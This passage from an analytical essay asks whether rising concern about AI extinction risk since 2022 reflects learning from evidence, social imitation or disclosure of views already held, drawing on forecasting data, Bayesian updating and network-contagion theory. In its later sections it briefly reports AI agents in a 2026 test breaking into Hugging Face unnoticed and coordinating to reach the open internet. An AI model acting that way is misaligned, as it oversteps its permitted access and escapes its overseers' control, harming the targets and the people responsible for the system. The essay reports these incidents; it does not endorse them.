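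Hinton told Will Knight of WIRED in May 2023 that he had asked PaLM to explain a joke he had just made up, and it did. For years he had been telling people that machines would take a long time to manage this. He also noticed that PaLM contained much more knowledge than any one person, although it was far simpler than a human brain, which has perhaps a hundred times as many connections as the largest language models. He concluded that its method of learning might be better than the brain's. He also thought digital systems had another advantage, because thousands of copies can each learn something different and then share it all at once.

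Hinton's reasons rest on evidence, and the joke came from PaLM, a model the public could not use. His change of mind was therefore less a reaction to the excitement over ChatGPT than its timing suggests. His argument is mainly about when machines will surpass people. It gives reason to expect danger only if one also accepts, as he does, that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Critics can reject that premise and still accept everything he says about PaLM.

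By September 2026, Hinton gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The same article mentions more than 270 experts who also gave a figure of 10%, but for a disaster within five years that causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Bengio had known the arguments about danger for years, and he recommended Russell's *Human Compatible* when it came out in 2019. But he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT's command of language prompted him to change his mind, mainly about how soon it could arrive. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he now thought it could come within years or decades. In an essay published that August, he added that it is painful for researchers to think their life's work might do great harm, and that this had made it easier for him to look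 away.

Both accounts are the men's own recollections. People tend to remember having been persuaded by evidence, and neither man could easily know how much his colleagues' reactions had influenced him. But Hinton's account is at least specific, because he had named a test in advance and a machine then passed it.

### How forecasters moved

Some forecasters had revised their opinions before ChatGPT. In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved her date for a 50% chance of transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of a "weakly general" AI system had moved about a decade closer that spring, around the time of PaLM. These people were already paying attention and reacted to evidence of what AI could do when it appeared, so they are the best evidence that learning alone could change opinions a lot.

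Even forecasters had reason to think they were underestimating AI progress. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on a set of competition maths problems, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate tricks, which was one of the few questions about safety.

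The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. The participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Participants debated for months, but the gap between the two groups barely narrowed.

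In 2025 the institute checked the participants' shorter-term predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

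This supports the learning explanation, because people who had predicted slow progress and then saw fast progress should have changed their views. It gives much weaker support to the higher risk estimates, because across all the questions it could score, the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

A smaller project by the same institute suggests why. In the spring of 2023, just after GPT-4 was released, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But both groups thought very powerful AI would probably exist by then, with medians of 88% and 90%. Dividing each group's first estimate by its second gives a rough measure of the risk it expected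 if such AI arrived, which was about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The sceptics already expected AI far more capable than GPT-4, so a better chatbot was unlikely to settle the disagreement.

Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than experts do on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from the spring of 2026 of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. In 2022 superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did, so some of them may have learned from their mistakes.

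### Predictable updating

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argues that if people keep underestimating AI and then revising their opinions in the same direction, they could have made some of those revisions sooner. He had worked on the subject for years and had long expected models like the newest ones, yet they still made the danger feel more real to him. He advises people who can foresee becoming more worried to be more worried now.

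The argument follows from the rules of probability. If H is a claim and E is something that may or may not happen, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

Someone's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

A woman in 2020 might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the chance that an AI will pass a bar exam by 2023 at 40%. She expects to raise her risk estimate to 8% if one passes and to keep it at 2% if none does. Her average future estimate is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2%, or 4.4%, so her estimate in 2020 should already be 4.4%. When GPT-4 passes the exam and she moves from 2% to 8%, only 3.6 of the six percentage points are a response to news, because she could have worked out the other 2.4 in 2020.

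The same rule limits how much alarm anyone can expect to feel later. A person who puts the risk at 1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10% or higher. The rule also applies when people can expect their alarm to fade, so someone who notices that they always become frightened after a dramatic news story and calm down a month later should discount the fear while they feel it.

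The expected date of HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys has moved from 2060 to 2047 to 2042, but this is only weak evidence that researchers broke the rule. Two revisions in the same direction are common even among perfectly rational people, each survey questioned different researchers, and the rule is about probabilities, not median dates. Still, anyone who feels sure that the next survey will give an earlier date should ask why they don't already believe that date themselves. The forecasters' repeated underestimates are better evidence of a habit, though several of those underestimates were about closely related tests.

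A large change of mind can still be rational if the evidence was unlikely. Suppose someone puts the probability of H at 5% and then sees evidence nine times as likely if H is true as if it is false. He should raise his estimate to 32%. If he had thought beforehand that he had only about a 9% chance of seeing that evidence, and that his estimate would otherwise fall to 2.2%, the average of the two estimates, weighted by probability, is still 5%, so he had no reason to raise his estimate before seeing the evidence.

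Large changes in estimates are also reasonable for people who are considering an argument properly for the first time. The formula assumes that a person has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, which nobody has done. Large changes were therefore reasonable for many of the researchers who had never thought about the long-term future of AI before 2023, even if they were slow to consider it.

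Bengio is a harder case. He had known Russell's argument since at least 2019, so he could have asked himself then how he would feel if a machine learned to hold a conversation within a few years. If he thought at the time that this was very unlikely, his large revision in 2023 was consistent with his earlier beliefs. But anyone who still thought so in the autumn of 2022 had not taken much account of PaLM.

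## How to tell learning from imitation

Two friends who both start worrying about AI in the spring of 2023 may have influenced each other, or they may have separately read the same news about GPT-4. Someone who knows only that they are friends and when each changed their mind usually can't tell which happened. Any claim that concern about AI spread from person to person has the same problem.

### Why both explanations can fit

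The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he explained the name by imagining an observer who watches a person and their reflection in a mirror. The reflection might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the reflection's, or both might respond to something else. An observer who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour could not tell which was true, however long they watched.

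Manski calls it an "endogenous effect" when people become more likely to do something because others in their group do it, as in herding and social contagion. In a "correlated effect", members of a group behave alike because they have similar characteristics or surroundings. If a whole laboratory becomes worried after testing the same new model, that is a correlated effect, even if nobody there discusses it.

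Suppose two university departments try out a new chatbot. Everyone in the first department spends 10 hours testing it, and everyone in the second spends 20. Nobody was worried about AI beforehand. Afterwards, average concern on a 100-point scale is 20 in the first department and 40 in the second.

One explanation is that each hour of testing adds 2 points of concern and colleagues have no effect on one another. Another is that each hour adds only 1 point, but everyone also takes on half of their department's average concern. The second explanation also gives 10 + 20/2 = 20 in the first department and 20 + 40/2 = 40 in the second, so both fit the data perfectly.

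In general, if each person's concern is β times the group's average plus γ times the hours of testing, the group's average is

γ × hours / (1 − β).

From the data, we can estimate only the ratio γ/(1 − β), which is 2 here. That ratio fits pure learning (β = 0), where each hour adds 2 points, but it also fits a department where people take on 90% of the average (β = 0.9) and each hour adds 0.2 points.

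Learning would be easier to tell from imitation if people in the same department had tested the chatbot for different lengths of time. An extra hour would then go with 2 more points of concern if colleagues had no effect on each other, and with 1 more point if everyone took on half of the department's average concern. But in the working paper that preceded his article, Manski (1991) showed that researchers can't detect social effects this way unless they already know which group influences each person. An AI researcher might follow her department, her former supervisor or a few hundred strangers on social media.

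Friendship makes it harder to tell learning from imitation. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" A boy might say yes because his friend's example would inspire him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because both are standing on a bridge that is falling down. Similarly, a model release could make two friends worry about AI without either influencing the other.

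Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Imagine that half of a profession enjoys speculative arguments. After ChatGPT, 60% of that half become worried about AI, compared with 10% of the others, and nobody influences anybody. Suppose also that 80% of friendships are between people of the same type. If Alice is worried, the chance that her friend Ben becomes worried is 46%. If she isn't, it is 29%. Her opinion seems contagious, although it has no effect on him.

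In this example, a researcher could solve the problem by finding out who enjoys speculative arguments. Among people who enjoy them, Ben's chance of worrying is 60% whatever Alice thinks. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if nobody has measured the trait that links friendship to opinion, data on friendships and opinions can't separate homophily from contagion without strong assumptions. Hardly anyone has measured such traits among people who worry about AI.

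Knowing who changed first doesn't help much in telling learning from imitation. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) describes two students, Cam and Sam, who live in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly, while Sam takes the bus to a distant shop for several months before giving in. Both were responding to the restaurants, but the delay makes it look as if Sam copied Cam. Similarly, a researcher who took until June to read about GPT-4 could seem to be imitating one who read about it in March.

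The order of events is also in dispute for society as a whole. Some critics argue that talk of extinction drove hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, as a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. A graph of investment and concern rising together would fit either explanation.

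### Six tests

Learning, imitation and disclosure (people voicing an opinion they already held) can each produce the same rise in public concern, but they should produce different patterns in other data.

| Test | If people learned | If people imitated | If people disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opinions change after informative results, even little-known ones | Opinions change after other people speak, even without new results | Statements increase when speaking becomes safer |
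| Who moved first | Those who saw the evidence first | Those most exposed to worried people | Worried people with the least to lose |
| Anonymous and public answers | Both change | Both change, or only public answers if people are just conforming | Public answers catch up with anonymous ones |
| Reasons | Particular results, and what they changed | General reasons, or ones that others had already given | Reasons that the person held before the event |
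| Later evidence | Opinions move with it, up or down | Opinions follow the group more than the evidence | Statements follow the cost of speaking |
| After attention falls | Belief lasts unless contrary evidence appears | Belief tends to fade as others lose interest | Belief lasts, though people may fall silent again |

The strongest timing evidence for learning comes from the forecasters who, by the summer of 2022, already expected powerful AI sooner than they had before. ChatGPT had not yet made AI front-page news. But some of them may have followed Metaculus's combined forecast, which the site's users can see. Most machine-learning researchers shortened their forecasts later, although PaLM had been public for months. AI Impacts ran no survey between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, so we can't tell whether those researchers were responding to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the open letters.

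People with early access to evidence sometimes changed their views before others did. PaLM, for example, impressed Hinton before the public could use it. The extinction statement reached a few prominent experts before it reached employees of the large laboratories. We would expect that order if the employees were imitating the experts, but the experts also knew a great deal about AI, and it isn't clear whose names the employees had seen.

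Public warnings multiplied in 2023, while researchers' survey estimates of the danger hardly changed. This favours the explanation that people were disclosing concerns they already had. But the people who issued warnings and those who answered surveys are different groups, and there don't seem to be any data on what the same researchers said anonymously and under their own names before and after ChatGPT.

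Hinton's reasons were specific, and the pause letter's signatories gave so many different ones that they can't all have been repeating one another. But Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity* (2026). His difficulty is only weak evidence of imitation, because people can have good grounds for expecting to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. People can also borrow specific reasons from others. Nobody appears to have compared the reasons of a representative sample of worried people.

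Superforecasters seem to have learned from later evidence. They underestimated AI progress in 2022 and now expect at least one ability sooner than experts do. The American public's level of concern barely changed between 2023 and 2025 as AI systems improved, which doesn't look like learning, though the wording of Pew's question may have hidden some of the change. We haven't had a long run of reassuring evidence, such as several years of slow progress, so we can't tell whether worried people would become less worried as readily as they become more worried.

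The last test needs a period in which attention fell, and 2024 and 2025 provide one.

### When attention fell and came back

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for very long, even if the problem is important. It suddenly becomes prominent, stays so for a short time and then gradually fades from view, though still largely unresolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages:

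1. the pre-problem stage
2. alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm
3. realising the cost of significant progress
4. gradual decline of public interest
5. the post-problem stage

AI risk fits the early stages fairly well. Specialists had discussed it for years before most people heard of it. Alarm spread in 2023, along with enthusiasm for pauses, summits and new regulators. It then became clearer that slowing AI down could mean giving up profits and perhaps a lead over China.

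Attention declined after that. According to a Bloomberg article relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, and most of the attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. Politicians' focus shifted too. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and a month later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

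Belief did not decline in the same way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that polls consistently put the share of people concerned about losing control of AI at around 60%. But respondents to a June 2025 survey they cite, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even around the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so they had an interest in showing that the extinction message failed, but their figures for belief agree with the other polls.

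The persistence of public concern counts against the idea that it was a brief scare that depended on constant news coverage. It is much weaker evidence that the public had learned something from ChatGPT, because many Americans already had such worries years before ChatGPT's release. Imitated beliefs can also last, as when people take their religion from their parents and keep it for life. A collapse in concern within a year would have been strong evidence against learning, but its survival fits several explanations.

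*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* also found that organisations are most active during or just after the peak of public concern. If AI followed this pattern, the committees and institutes that governments created in late 2023 were partly a response to public alarm, and counting them as separate evidence of danger counts that alarm twice. New institutions can also sustain attention to an issue after the public loses interest, an effect that critics say Downs neglected.

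Attention returned in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI revealed the July break-in by its agents. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test had not known about the intrusion. Other developers then admitted to similar incidents, and later reports described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. In September OpenAI released a more powerful model, Astra, and within days Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown.

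Some people had good reason to become more worried after the intrusion. A few months earlier, in the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. The median expert said 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster said 0.1% and 2.4%. When told to assume rapid AI progress, participants roughly doubled their estimates. If the institute asked the same participants again, it could measure how much the summer's events had changed the minds of people who are used to having their predictions checked.

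### Three resignations

Coxon was not the first researcher to leave a leading AI company with a public warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, compared his post on X with two earlier ones for Fortune:

| Researcher | Company and date | Warning | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
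| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

If the three warnings were the same, something else must explain the difference in their reach. Lichtenberg slightly overstates the similarity in describing Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike complained about his employer's priorities, while Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* (2026), a Romanian account of a New York Times essay. Readers need no knowledge of AI companies to find that alarming. Still, Sharma's warning was not mild, and it came from the same company only seven months earlier.

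The Hugging Face intrusion had made the danger easier to imagine during those seven months, and Astra was new. Americans had also turned against data centres. Several pollsters found that opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's post. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People already angry with AI companies about their electricity bills had a new reason to share a post attacking those companies, whatever they thought about extinction.

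Coxon's colleagues also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and two other safety researchers there supported Coxon's account. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Endorsements like these can start a cascade, but they can also be good evidence, because the endorsers knew far more about AI than most of Coxon's readers did.

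Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg suggests that an early post can take off because of an algorithm's timing or which accounts share it first. February and September differed in so many ways that nobody can work out from these posts how much each difference contributed. Pollsters could narrow down the causes. If anger about data centres was the main cause, fear of extinction should have risen most in places with disputed projects. If the intrusion was the main cause, fear should have risen in most places from late July, several weeks before Coxon's post.

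View counts are weak evidence of what people believe, because one person can account for several views and people also share posts to mock them. Lichtenberg points out that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

### Experiments with the message

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning people to see different messages at the same time. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments of this kind, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi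 used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in a single style, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the increase in the third experiment was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

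Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so neither homophily nor a shared event can explain the difference. A few minutes of alarming news can therefore make people slightly more worried. But the experiments don't show whether those people were learning or imitating, because a headline about prominent scientists fearing extinction was new evidence to anyone who hadn't heard of those fears. Participants answered straight after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up to see whether the effect lasted. They recruited people through an online panel, balanced for gender and political ideology, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the general population.

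A different experiment could come closer to separating learning from imitation. One group would read about a test in which an AI system evaded its controls, a second would read only that a thousand people had signed a letter, and a third would also learn that most of the signatories had followed a few famous people. Readers who weigh the evidence should be less persuaded by the third version than by the second. If both had the same effect, readers would be making the naive herd's mistake of treating copied choices as independent judgments.

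Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the same correction. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but points out that the experiments don't show how such talk affects funding and regulation, where money and time spent on one problem may not be available for another.

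People may also believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them of all the themes tested, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most.

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 involved a much longer message. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

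| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if people were learning, because the arguments were new to the people who moved most. But newcomers are also the most likely to defer to a confident speaker, so imitation would produce much the same table. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, take it as a sign of updating that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But naive herding makes people more confident too, so this doesn't distinguish learning from imitation either.

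The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the organisers hoped to hear, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an impressive talk might have made people feel they had known very little. The "experts" are too few to support any conclusion, since only two changed their answers.

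Even before the talk, 93% of this self-selected audience agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A more informative test would randomly assign volunteers to hear either Soares or an equally skilled sceptic, then survey them again three months later. If both speakers moved their audiences equally far toward their own views, the shift at Harvard would mostly show that a good talk is persuasive.

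### What a contagious origin shows

Critics often treat the way a fear spread as a reason to reject it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article in which critics said claims about extinction from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, told CityNews that such scenarios help the leading laboratories recruit. He also said the arguments are unsound, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

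If people learn that a belief spread by imitation, they should give less weight to the number of believers, but they shouldn't treat the imitation as evidence against the belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some claim about AI is true. She then hears that ten researchers have independently come to believe it, and treats each opinion as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her estimate rises to about 87%. If she later discovers that nine of them copied the tenth, she should count only one opinion, which gives about 14%, still slightly above the 10% she started with.

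Her estimate could fall below 10% if she looked for independent evidence and found none, but not merely because she discovered that people had copied one another. Suppose a true claim would have had an 80% chance of producing such evidence by now, and a false one 50%. The chance of finding none is then 20% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers her estimate from 14% to about 6%.

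Some people dismissed AI risk before 2022 because everyone they respected did. Their numbers were also poor evidence about the risk, but their conformity didn't show that the danger was real.

We don't need to solve the reflection problem to decide how much to discount the number of people who agree. Ogburn gives a formula for the effective size of a sample in which people's answers are correlated, a more general version of the one that reduced 350 signatures to about five independent opinions. The formula depends only on how strong the correlations are, not on what caused them. A hundred people who all reacted to GPT-4 may therefore provide no more independent opinions than a hundred people who copied one another. But in the first case we can also examine GPT-4 itself and count its abilities once as evidence.

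Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a better argument from origins. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to destroy civilisation, and none of them has, so people seem to look for technological apocalypses more often than real ones occur. This is a fair reason to start with a low estimate when a new prediction of doom becomes popular. It is less useful for extinction, because people can only look back on a record in which humanity survived. Palladium accepts that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately. A fear that people learn from others can also be correct. For example, most people learned to fear Covid from the news and from one another in early 2020, and the virus went on to kill millions.

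Evaluating the reasoning means checking one claim at a time. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could start a nuclear war. CityNews reports that they thought this impossible "at present" because the systems that control the weapons have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments made AI models part of the decision to launch, or if the models gained unauthorised access. Someone who disagrees can point to a weak safeguard, and the number of people who saw Coxon's post doesn't affect whether it is weak.
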